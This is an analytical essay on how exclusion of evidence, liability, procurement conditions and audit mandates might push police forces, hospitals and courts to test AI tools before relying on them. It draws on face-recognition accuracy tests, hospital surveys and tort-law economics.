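# Remedies that deter institutions from relying on unvalidated AI tools

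## Unvalidated tools and the four remedies

Police forces, hospitals, employers, government agencies and law firms use AI tools to pick out suspects, flag sick patients, rank job applicants and draft court filings. Often nobody has measured how frequently such a tool is wrong in the setting where people rely on it. The law has four main ways to push an institution to measure this or give up the tool. Courts can refuse the tool's output as evidence. People harmed by its errors can sue. Governments can attach conditions to public purchases, and they can order audits.

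There is little evidence on which of these remedies change how institutions use AI tools, and what exists is recent. Researchers have studied a similar question about the police for more than half a century. Since 1914, American federal courts have excluded evidence that officers obtained through unconstitutional searches, partly in the hope that officers would then search lawfully, and researchers have been trying to find out whether they do.

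### What it means to validate a tool

Validation means measuring how often a tool errs on cases and under conditions like those in which the institution will use it. A tool is unvalidated if an institution uses it without such a measurement, or with one made only by the seller or under different conditions. An unvalidated tool may be excellent, but nobody knows whether it is.

A police face-recognition search shows why the words "under conditions like those" matter. A detective starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. An officer submits it to software that compares it with a database, typically of mugshots or driving-licence photos, and returns a list of possible matches for an officer to review, according to the Policing Project at New York University's law school. The software ranks the stored photos by their similarity to the probe. The police can set how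 many candidates it returns and a threshold, which is the minimum similarity score a photo needs to be listed. Garvie (2023), writing for the American association of criminal defence lawyers, notes that a list can hold anything from no photos to hundreds, and that the officer decides which of them, if any, is a likely match. In the Michigan search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the list held 243 faces from a database of 49 million, and the examiner chose number nine, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

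If the man on the camera has never had his photo taken by the police or the licensing office, software with no threshold still returns a full list of other people, with whoever looks most like him at the top. The software is working as designed, and the list does little harm as long as everyone treats it as a set of leads. The US Department of Justice recommends that a candidate never be the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest. The Michigan State Police print a warning in capitals at the top of their form that the document "is not a positive identification". The harm comes when a detective treats the list as an identification, as police in Jacksonville, Florida, did in the cases described in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

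Three kinds of test give different error rates for such a search. The seller's own test takes the least work for the buyer, who only has to read the results. But the seller chooses the photos and has a strong incentive to choose ones that make the tool look accurate.

Testing by an independent laboratory removes that conflict of interest. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports one of the most detailed public tests of this kind, on the software that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and placed one reference photo of each among about 180,000 real custody photos. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of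 the 3,513 searches. Results for people who were not in the database were very different and depended almost entirely on the threshold.

| Threshold | Person in the database: search found them | Person not in the database: search returned a false candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

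So the same software is nearly perfect or wrong every time, depending on a setting and on whether the culprit is on file. The averages also hide differences by race and sex in who gets falsely listed. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-candidate rate was 0.04% for searches on white faces, 5.5% for Black faces and 9.9% for Black women.

Even this careful test does not validate the search as police run it. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, while a real probe may be a blurred still from above a shop door. The real database is also about a hundred times larger. The laboratory did not include officers, so the test did not measure how often a trained reviewer rejects a false candidate. The Policing Project compares laboratory testing to testing a race car's engine, which is useful but does not show how the car handles in traffic. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial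 recognition isn't with the biometrics* quotes Katie Kinsey, the group's chief of staff, who has made the same complaint about American practice. She says that systems get near-perfect scores on clear photos, but that there is no independent test with poor images and an officer picking from a list.

Database size is one condition that matters more than it may seem. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students study photos of a man and then look for him in six-photo lineups. In some lineups, the man was replaced by the closest lookalike that a face search had found. Students picked the innocent lookalike in about 8% of these lineups when the search had covered 500 images, and in 20% when it had covered 24,000. The students studied photographs in a quiet room, all the faces were of Black men, and even the largest database was tiny by police standards. The exact figures therefore won't carry over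 to real witnesses, but the direction of the effect probably will, because a bigger database contains closer lookalikes, which fool witnesses as well as the software. A detective who asks an eyewitness to confirm a lead from a face search is thus getting a less independent check than it seems.

A test under local conditions examines the tool as one institution runs it, with its own cameras, database, settings and staff. For example, academics studied Essex Police's live face recognition system, which uses cameras to scan passers-by for wanted people. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the study found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other groups. The force stopped using the cameras. It says in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow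 Essex police trial* that it worked with the supplier on the software, sought a further academic assessment, revised its procedures and decided to resume using the cameras. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the supplier's claims at face value and deploying a system it had not tested.

Local records cannot replace a local test. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of police searches produced no match or lead. Many of the people police look for may not be on file, in which case an empty result is correct, so this figure is not an error rate. To count errors, a tester has to know the right answer to each search beforehand, and ordinary casework rarely provides it.

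### Why an institution may skip the test

An institution that adopts an AI tool benefits from its speed immediately. Testing the tool costs money, takes time, and may reveal problems, while the tool's errors mostly harm other people. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match in a face search puts at risk the people whose photos are in the database, not the unknown person on camera. Anyone in the database may become a suspect because they resemble that person.

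The British search fits this pattern. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's work, the government added face search to the national police database in 2013, upgraded it in 2021 and commissioned the independent test only in the winter of 2023. Police now run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that after the first results came in, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month.

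The forces were partly right, because a stricter threshold discards true matches along with false ones, and with blurred stills it may discard many more true matches than the laboratory's table suggests. A test on clear photographs cannot show how many of the lost leads were good. But the chiefs heard complaints about lost leads from colleagues within weeks, whereas a false candidate usually complains to nobody because he doesn't know he was on a list. By November 2025 the forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, Wilding and Boffey write, but the number of people whom police had questioned by mistake was unknown. Even the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular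 contact with the Home Office and the police.

A test does not by itself change what an institution does, but this one had some effect. The Home Office bought a replacement and had it independently tested before using it.

### The four remedies

The remedies differ in who sets them off, at what point, and who ends up paying.

| Remedy | Who triggers it | When | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
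| Exclusion: a judge keeps evidence out of a case | The opposing party, in criminal cases the defendant | After use, once a case is in court | The side that loses the evidence; in criminal cases the prosecution and the public |
| Liability: the institution pays damages | A person whom the error harmed | After the harm | The institution, its insurer or the taxpayer |
| Purchasing rule: a public body must meet a condition before it buys or uses a tool | The body's own buyers and lawyers | Before use | The buyer, and the seller who has to supply proof |
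| Audit mandate: a law requires an examination of the tool, usually by an outsider and often with a published result | A regulator, or a date in the statute | Before use or at intervals | The institution or the regulator |

Exclusion and liability both depend on someone who knows that a tool was involved and has a reason to fight, so a falsely listed man who never hears of it can start neither. Purchasing rules and audits can work without a victim's complaint, but only if an official is willing to tell colleagues no. After the laboratory's results came out, the APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee English and Welsh police forces, asked for independent assessment before deployment, arguing that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework". The ICO has since audited face recognition at Essex and Leicestershire police. In November 2026 the British government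 announced that it would create an independent watchdog for such tools (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

Some rules fall outside all four remedies. A 2026 Indiana law, which Argueta and colleagues discuss, forbids police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. The law limits the harm from false candidates and may well prevent wrongful arrests, but it doesn't require anyone to find out how common false candidates are.

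Institutional deterrence is a remedy's effect on an organisation's training, policies and purchases. It depends on whether the remedy's consequences fall on the organisation or on one employee. For example, a detective who loses a case may be more careful next time, while the department that chose the software and never tested it carries on as before.

### Weeks, Mapp and the purpose of exclusion

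In the United States, the exclusionary rule generally keeps evidence from an unconstitutional search or seizure out of a criminal trial. Suppression is a court's order applying the rule to a particular item. *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (Oaks 1970), which opened the serious empirical debate, traces the rule through several Supreme Court cases. The Court first suggested the rule in 1886, then ignored it for almost thirty years. *Weeks v. United States* (1914) made it binding in federal courts. In 1949 the Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches also applied to the states, but declined to require them to follow the exclusionary rule. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) imposed that requirement, which brought most police officers under the rule because most American policing is state and local.

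Judges have given two reasons for the exclusionary rule. The first is judicial integrity, because a court that uses the proceeds of a crime by the police takes part in the crime. In *Weeks* the Court wrote that approving such methods would affirm "a manifest neglect if not an open defiance" of the Constitution. The second is deterrence. Police have less reason to obtain evidence illegally if they can't use it in court, and the Court explained in 1960 that the rule works "by removing the incentive to disregard" the constitutional guarantee.

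Oaks doubted that any court had ever decided a case on the ground of judicial integrity. He noted that American courts would still try a defendant whom officers had kidnapped to bring him there, and that English and Canadian courts had no exclusionary rule at the time but were not obviously corrupt. Courts had relied on deterrence, however. In 1965 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Mapp* to old convictions because freeing those prisoners could not deter searches that police had already made. That reasoning makes the rule depend on a claim about police behaviour, and Oaks found no convincing evidence for or against it.

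The bargain remains controversial. Smith (2022) writes in *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?* that the justices still weigh the loss of relevant, reliable evidence against the deterrence of misconduct, and have narrowed the rule without abolishing it. For example, the good-faith exception admits evidence if police reasonably relied on a warrant, statute, precedent or record.

### Illegal evidence and unreliable evidence

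If police break into a flat without a warrant and find a kilogram of heroin, the search is illegal, but Oaks writes that such evidence "is just as reliable as evidence obtained by legal means". A court that suppresses it gives up reliable evidence and perhaps lets a guilty person go. Leaving integrity aside, the only benefit is better behaviour in future searches, so the public gains nothing if the police don't respond.

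An untested face search resembles the improper lineups and interrogations that Oaks set apart from search-and-seizure cases, because a bad method can also make the evidence false. If an output is often wrong, excluding it deprives the court of little accurate evidence and may protect an innocent defendant. The judge does not need a theory of how police respond to incentives to justify this, and any deterrence is an added benefit. American courts already test whether expert and technical evidence rests on sound methods soundly applied, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. Rule 707 is an attempt to extend that test to machine output.

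"Little" may be too optimistic. An unvalidated tool can still be accurate, and the British software put the right face first almost every time when the photo was clear and the person was on file. A court that excludes such a tool's output will sometimes lose good evidence, and it can't tell how often because the tool hasn't been validated.

Exclusion for unreliability also differs from the exclusionary rule in that the institution may be able to fix the problem afterwards. An untested tool can still be tested, and if it passes, its output may be admitted at the next trial, whereas nothing police do after an illegal search can make it legal. Exclusion for unreliability therefore rewards testing more directly than the exclusionary rule could.

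But a reliability test does not reach face searches, because prosecutors don't present the results in court. British police treat the results as intelligence rather than evidence, and American guidance calls them leads. The prosecutor instead presents the witness who picked the suspect from a lineup, or the gun that officers found when they arrested him. The gun is real evidence whether or not the search was reliable. To keep it out, the defendant has to argue that a candidate match from an untested tool did not give the police probable cause, so the arrest was unlawful. This is again exclusion for illegality, which suppresses true evidence and is subject to the good-faith exception.

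## How a remedy changes the decision to test a tool

The economics of accident law starts from a simple idea, which is that people take a precaution if it costs them less than it saves them. Here the precaution is a test of the tool, and it saves the penalties that the institution would otherwise pay for the tool's errors. An institution that looks only at its own budget will therefore test if

> cost of testing < (harms averted) × (chance that a harm leads to a penalty) × (size of the penalty) × (share the institution itself bears)

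The four terms on the right multiply, so if one is close to zero, the others hardly matter. For example, a ten-million-dollar jury award to the victim of a false face match will do little to deter a police department if the city pays it, or if almost no victims learn that software picked them out.

A test doesn't prevent wrongful arrests by itself, so the first term assumes that the department acts on the result by setting a stricter threshold, retraining its examiners or giving up the tool. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, build their model on the same point, that knowing about a risk is useful only if people learn about it before they choose their precautions. The British police chiefs who reversed their order for a stricter threshold gave up much of their test's potential to prevent harm.

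### A worked example

A hypothetical police department runs 1,000 face searches a year with untested software, and they lead to four wrongful arrests. If the department tests the software each year and acts on the results, the number falls to one. The yearly test costs $60,000. One in ten wrongful arrests leads to a $300,000 payment.

A wrongful arrest then costs $30,000 on average. The test prevents three of them and saves $90,000, which is $30,000 more than the test costs.

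If the city instead covers 80% of every payment and the department covers 20%, the department's saving drops to $18,000. The test still costs $60,000, so a chief who watches his budget won't pay for it, even though the software and its victims are the same.

Or suppose that the department bears every payment, but that an institution that never tested escapes half of its payments because it didn't know its error rate. A department that has tested can't use that excuse. Without the test, the department expects to pay $60,000 a year for four wrongful arrests. With it, the department expects to pay $30,000 for one. The saving is $30,000, half the price of the test, and ignorance pays. (The chance of a penalty now depends on whether the department tested, so the single "chance" in the formula no longer works. The department has to compare its whole expected bill with and without the test.)

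| Invented case | Expected payments, untested | Expected payments, tested | Saving | Worth a $60,000 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department bears every payment | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Department bears 20% | $24,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Untested department escapes half its payments | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Only an untested department has to pay | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | Yes |

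Even a less generous excuse than the one in the third row can make testing not worth its cost. With these numbers, that happens once an untested department escapes more than a quarter of its payments. To make up for a 20% share, lawmakers would have to more than triple either the payment, from $300,000 to $1 million, or the chance of a payment, from one in ten to one in three.

The decision also depends on a force's size, and small departments have the least reason to test. A force that runs 10,000 searches a year with the same error rates would save $180,000 even at a 20% share, and its test need not cost more, because the number of trial searches needed doesn't depend on how many searches the force runs. Twenty small departments could split the cost at $3,000 each and all save more than they spent, but each would rather wait for a neighbour to pay. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016)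 describes a version of this problem, that no single firm has enough incentive to find out whether a precaution is worth its cost. Sharing also works better for a laboratory test than for a test of one department's local conditions, which is mostly useless to the others.

How much testing would be good for the public is a separate question. If a wrongful arrest does $100,000 of harm to the person arrested, a test that prevents three is worth having if it costs society less than $300,000. Even a department that bears every payment would refuse to spend more than $90,000 on it. To close that gap when only one victim in ten collects, each payment would have to be ten times the harm.

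### The officer, the department and the city

A detective decides whether to treat a person the software has matched as a suspect, the department's leaders decide whether to buy and test the software, and the city or its insurer may pay the damages if something goes wrong. Indemnification, in which an employer pays damages awarded against its employee, relieves the detective of most or all of the cost. Qualified immunity, a US defence that shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law, makes any award of damages less likely.

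In the 20% case, a $60,000 test still saves the city and the department $90,000 between them. The city therefore has good reason to want the test, and could charge the department for the payments it causes or refuse to fund untested software. An insurer could do something similar through its premiums and policy terms. So a split budget stops the test only if the party that pays doesn't know about the tool or can't get the department to act.

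When a court excludes a tool's output from evidence, it weakens the prosecutor's case. But the detective may already have received credit for the arrest, and the people who bought the software may never hear about the ruling.

A police department isn't a firm, and its chief may fear bad press or a rise in burglaries far more than a payment. The formula can account for this if "penalty" means anything the decision-maker would hate to lose, but then nobody can put a dollar figure on the penalty, and almost any behaviour can be made to fit. The theory is more reliable for comparing two remedies, or two ways of dividing the costs, than for predicting how much testing there will be.

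### Strict liability and negligence

Courts can make an institution pay under one of two basic rules. Under strict liability, an institution that causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard, called due care.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two with a small model. In it, *x* is what someone spends on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm an accident does. The socially best level of spending, *x\**, minimizes the total, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays both parts of this total, so he chooses *x\** out of self-interest.

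Under negligence he also chooses *x\**, if the court sets due care there. Spending more gains him nothing, because he already escapes liability at *x\**. If he spends less, he has to pay for the harm, and his total cost is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which is more than the *x\** he would pay by meeting the standard.

In theory, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care, but negligence is harder to apply to untested tools. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence also has to work out how much care was worth taking. That requires *p(x)*, the accident rate with and without the precaution, which is unknown if nobody has validated the tool.

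A court that guesses at the standard of care can set it too low or too high. Shavell shows that if injurers know the standard will be too low, they take only the care it requires. If a judge accepts the seller's accuracy report as due care, departments will file that report instead of testing the tool. If injurers can't predict how the court will err, they tend to take too much care as a precaution. If they know the standard will be far too high, they ignore it, take the level of care that suits them and pay damages when they lose.

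Courts can't observe some kinds of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In a face search, it might be how closely the examiner looks at a candidate before passing on the name. The negligence standard can't include such care, so an institution gains nothing under that standard by improving it. Under strict liability the institution does gain, because it pays less in damages when it makes fewer errors, whether or not anyone can see why the errors fell.

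Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that negligence, unlike strict liability, also fails to limit how often people do the risky thing. In the invented department, testing still leaves one wrongful arrest per 1,000 searches. If each wrongful arrest does $100,000 of harm, the expected harm per search is $100. A department that must pay for all the harm will run a search only if it is worth more than $100, which might rule out most shoplifting cases. Under negligence, a department that has met the due-care standard pays nothing for the remaining errors, so it has no reason to run fewer searches.

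Strict liability looks like the better rule for getting tools tested, but institutions will seldom face it because negligence is the normal rule. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2019) writes that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks the second condition is a mistake, since it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. An AI tool that every hospital uses would not meet that condition. Negligence rulings do give other institutions more guidance, however. When a court holds that a hospital should have tested a sepsis alarm on its own patients, other hospitals learn what the court expects of them, whereas an award under strict liability shows only that something went wrong.

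### When it pays not to know

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that negligence can reward an institution for not knowing its error rate, depending on the version of the rule. If the court judges the defendant by what a sensible institution would have found out, the defendant gains nothing by skipping the test. Other versions can produce too little investigation or too much. Strict liability creates the right incentive to learn without any such adjustment, because the institution pays for its errors whether or not it knew about them.

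The good-faith exception creates a similar problem for exclusion. Suppose a judge issues a warrant based on a face match. Officers who don't know how often the software errs can argue that they reasonably relied on the warrant. That would be harder to argue if they had a test report showing frequent errors and didn't tell the judge about it.

Regulators can change which tools institutions buy by refusing to accept ignorance of how a tool works as an excuse. US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, and in May 2022 the consumer finance regulator announced that they could not excuse a failure to do so by saying that their software was too complicated or opaque to understand. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, writes that the duty to give reasons had already made lenders more cautious about algorithms, may have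 steered them towards models that people can interpret, and had created a market for tools designed to comply. But the duty concerns reasons rather than error rates, so a lender can explain a refusal clearly and still be wrong about the applicant.

Insurance can make ignorance attractive even when a test is free. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, an institution doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous. It can find out for free and use the result to choose better precautions, but it may learn that its activity is dangerous and have to pay more from then on. In an invented example, a hospital that hasn't tested pays $60,000 a year for insurance and precautions. If it tests, it will pay either $20,000 or $90,000, with equal chances. Testing saves $5,000 on average, but a finance director who fears the $90,000 outcome may prefer not to test. Without insurance, the untested hospital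 would already face an uncertain loss, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that it then has reason to test.

They assume in their model that courts never err and that insurers can see how careful each customer is, so the model shows that insurance can discourage testing, not that it usually does. They also note that insurers often reprice policies every year, and that a hospital with a bad record may face a much higher premium.

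Publication rules can backfire in a similar way. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because they can withhold bad results. This also holds under negligence, but under strict liability firms are indifferent between the two rules. A law requiring sellers of AI tools to publish any test they run thus gives them some reason not to test. The obvious fix is to require the test as well as its publication.

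### Using the output where no court will see it

Institutions can also respond to a penalty by shifting the conduct to where the penalty doesn't apply, which economists call substitution. Police already keep face matches out of court by treating them as leads, and a department could do the same with any other tool whose output judges start to reject. The tool would be as error-prone as before, but its errors would almost never lead to a penalty.

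That chance is small to begin with, because suppression requires several things to happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of those arrested face charges, one in ten of those defendants contests the evidence, half of those who contest it know about the search, and judges side with one in five of those who know. Suppression would then follow one arrest in 200.

Excluding evidence from an illegal arrest also penalizes the police most when the tool was right. If the software picks out the robber and officers find the gun, a court can suppress the gun, but if the software picks out an innocent man and officers find nothing on him, there is nothing to suppress. Police pay damages for wrongful arrest, by contrast, when the tool was wrong. An institution that faced only exclusion would have little reason to care about its rate of false matches.

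A harsher penalty doesn't reliably help, because judges who hate to free a guilty defendant may become more willing to find the search lawful. Critics of the exclusionary rule add that it can hurt innocent defendants. Jurors who know that courts suppress evidence may assume that a weak prosecution case means the judge is withholding evidence from them, and convict on that assumption.

Purchasing rules and audit mandates don't depend on what reaches a court, so they are harder to avoid by keeping a tool's results out of evidence. Their deterrent effect depends on how likely an official is to check, and the department itself bears the penalty of losing a tool it wants. But a department can still avoid them by accepting a free trial that never counts as a purchase, or by asking a neighbouring force to run the search.

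### Giving up a useful tool

The formula compares testing a tool with using it untested. An institution can also drop the tool, and whether that is good depends on what replaces it.

Suppose the invented department's software saves $40,000 a year of detectives' time. Without it, detectives rely on tips and eyewitnesses and make six wrongful arrests in the same cases, compared with four using the untested software and one after testing. If people wrongfully arrested without the software collect payments as often as people wrongfully arrested with it, dropping the software would cost the department $220,000 a year, with $180,000 in payments and $40,000 in lost time. Testing and keeping the software costs $90,000, so the department keeps it.

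But victims may find it harder to win a case over a detective's hunch than over software that keeps a log. If only one victim in fifty collects for a human error, dropping the software costs the department just $76,000, so it does, and wrongful arrests rise to six. Economists call this over-deterrence. The payments for software errors are too high only relative to what the department pays for human errors.

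Liability for harm that the tool didn't cause has a similar effect. Shavell notes that injurers who have to pay for such harm may take excessive care or wrongly give up the activity. A police department that had to pay for every mistaken arrest after a face search, even when an eyewitness would have picked the same man anyway, might well stop using face searches.

Human error doesn't excuse the use of an unvalidated tool. Nobody knows whether such a tool is more accurate than a detective, and a police department that claims it is is only guessing. To find out, a tester has to measure the detective's errors on the same cases, and institutions have even less reason to pay for that than for testing the tool alone.

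### What the theory predicts

Several predictions follow, and evidence from courts, insurers and regulators could count against any of them.

1. **Testing follows the bill.** Institutions that pay for errors from their own budgets should test more than those whose city or insurer pays, unless the city or insurer demands a test. If departments test just as often when somebody else pays, then money is not what moves them.
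2. **Exclusion changes what reaches court more than what happens before.** After courts start rejecting a tool's output, prosecutors should offer it less often, while the number of searches may hardly move. A fall in suppression orders is therefore ambiguous. It could mean better searches or better-hidden ones, and Oaks's complaint about the evidence on police searches applies here too.
3. **Excuses reduce testing.** There should be fewer tests, or fewer written reports of them, where not knowing the error rate is a defence. Where failing to test counts as the fault, there should be more.
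4. **Institutions do what the checker can see.** If an official only asks whether a report exists, most reports should come from the seller, and few should cover local conditions.
5. **Small institutions test least,** even under the same law, unless they can share the cost.
6. **Lopsided penalties make institutions drop tools.** Researchers who count only how many institutions stopped using a tool would score this as a success. They would also have to count errors before and after, including those of the people who took over the work.

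## Surveys and case comparisons of institutions that use untested tools

The best evidence on how many institutions test their tools comes from American hospitals, because researchers survey them nationally. Many hospitals use predictive models to estimate a patient's risk of, for example, readmission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The American Hospital Association asks hospitals what share of these models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system, which is close to asking whether they have validated them.

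### What hospitals report

In 2023, 2,425 hospitals answered the association's questions about AI. A University of Minnesota summary of a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

The 61% seems to leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, who work for the federal office that funds the survey, separated the two groups:

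| What hospitals tested for | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2023 | Some or few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 17% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 29% | 17% |
| Performance after installation | not asked | 58% | not asked | 20% |

Reports on the same 2023 survey could put the share of hospitals that tested for accuracy at about 60% or at 80%. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, while the share testing most of their models rose.

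*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported lower figures from the 2024 survey, probably because it counted more hospitals as users of predictive models. It found that 66% of hospitals checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third did none of the three kinds of check on most of their models.

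Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used a model from their health-records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet suppliers' models need local testing more when they were developed on other hospitals' patients. Richer hospitals and members of larger health systems also tested more. Chang and colleagues found less testing at small, rural and independent hospitals. That fits the prediction that small institutions test least, but it is little evidence about the effect of penalties. A large hospital system already employs statisticians, so testing costs it less, and it may test more even if it fears lawsuits no more than a small hospital does.

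*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of health records, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospitalizations, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not easily notice these error rates because they see alerts one patient at a time.

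### How far to trust the answers

One person, typically the chief information officer, answers the survey for each hospital. A hospital that looked at fifty charts can give the same answer as one that followed thousands of admissions. The published figures also don't show what error rates the hospitals found, or whether they changed or dropped any models as a result.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% said they didn't know, which leaves about 3% who said they had tested none. Few executives will want to report that their hospital runs untested software on patients, and answering "don't know" lets them avoid admitting it.

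The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national mix of hospitals by size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for careful hospitals being more likely to reply. The true rate of testing is therefore probably lower than the reported rate, by an unknown amount. Part of the rise in reported testing between the two years may also come from a change in which hospitals replied.

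A separate 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, which *The VIBE-HI framework* cites, found that only 29% had an enforced policy for keeping an inventory of their AI and tracking where it came from, and 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days. An audit trail doesn't test accuracy, but it is hard for a hospital to test most of its models without a list of them.

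Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write clinical notes from recordings of patient visits. Counting only tools built into the health-records system, the share roughly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The testing figures above cover only predictive models, but they give some reason to worry about generative tools, because 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024.

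None of these surveys shows why a hospital tests its AI models. An administrator may fear a lawsuit or a regulator, or may want to know whether the model works.

### Police who arrested on a match alone

Reporters at the *Washington Post* spent about a year investigating what police departments did with face-recognition matches. Instead of asking the departments, they interviewed dozens of people and filed extensive public records requests. The Online News Association's *Arrested by AI*, an entry for a journalism prize, reports that at least 15 departments in 12 states arrested people whom the software had picked out, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own policy, which told officers to corroborate a match first.

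Officers often "confirmed" a match by comparing the two faces themselves or by showing the suspect's photo to an eyewitness in a lineup. The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues suggests that a witness is easily fooled by the same lookalike that the software wrongly matched.

The reporters also examined eight wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of them, failed to collect key evidence in five, and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three. Some officers in the wider investigation described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". The number of known wrongful arrests has since grown to more than a dozen, including two from the summer of 2025, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

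The prize entry refers to "zero scientific testing on the reliability of these tools". That is too strong, since laboratories have tested face-recognition software for years, but it is much closer to the truth if applied to the whole procedure, including the officer's part in it.

Fifteen departments are enough to show that a written policy doesn't reliably stop officers from treating a match as proof, but not to estimate how often they do it. Lazzaro writes that most departments don't have to report their searches and few keep records of them, so reporters could find the practice only where someone had documented it. The list of known wrongful arrests is also incomplete, because prosecutors often don't tell defendants about the search, and a defendant who pleads guilty to something he didn't do may never learn how the police found him.

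The investigation did find good evidence for one prediction of the theory. A ban is about as strict as a rule on a department's tools can be, but officers in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got around their cities' bans on police use of face recognition by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

### New York courts ask for numbers that nobody has

The police departments broke a rule they had, but lawyers in New York may be unable to follow the rules they face. In July 2026, *From Process to Evidence* (Williams 2026) examined the state's official record on legal AI. Williams, who works at one of the state's appellate courts, included any document that binds or guides people in the New York courts, either directly or because another document incorporates it. Ten documents and sets of documents qualified, including court rules, ethics opinions, bar association reports and training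 materials.

The newest court policy, which took effect in June 2026, contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing, including people who represent themselves, to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

To understand a tool's limitations, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task in hand. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A state bar report tells legal-aid offices to set success measures that include error rates, and experts from the National Center for State Courts recommend independent testing. But the state bar's own ethics guidelines instruct lawyers to vet tools for reliability even though they say that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

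Instead of the numbers, Williams found training courses, checklists, approval procedures and duties of review. For example, the court system's technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff. Its approval means that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it performs a particular task well.

Careful review catches some errors much better than others. A lawyer can look up every case that a draft cites and find the invented ones. But if the tool has missed the most important case, the draft won't show the omission, and she would have to redo the research to find it. A duty to review also doesn't guarantee that the review happens. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case from Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but a lawyer still filed documents containing fabrications.

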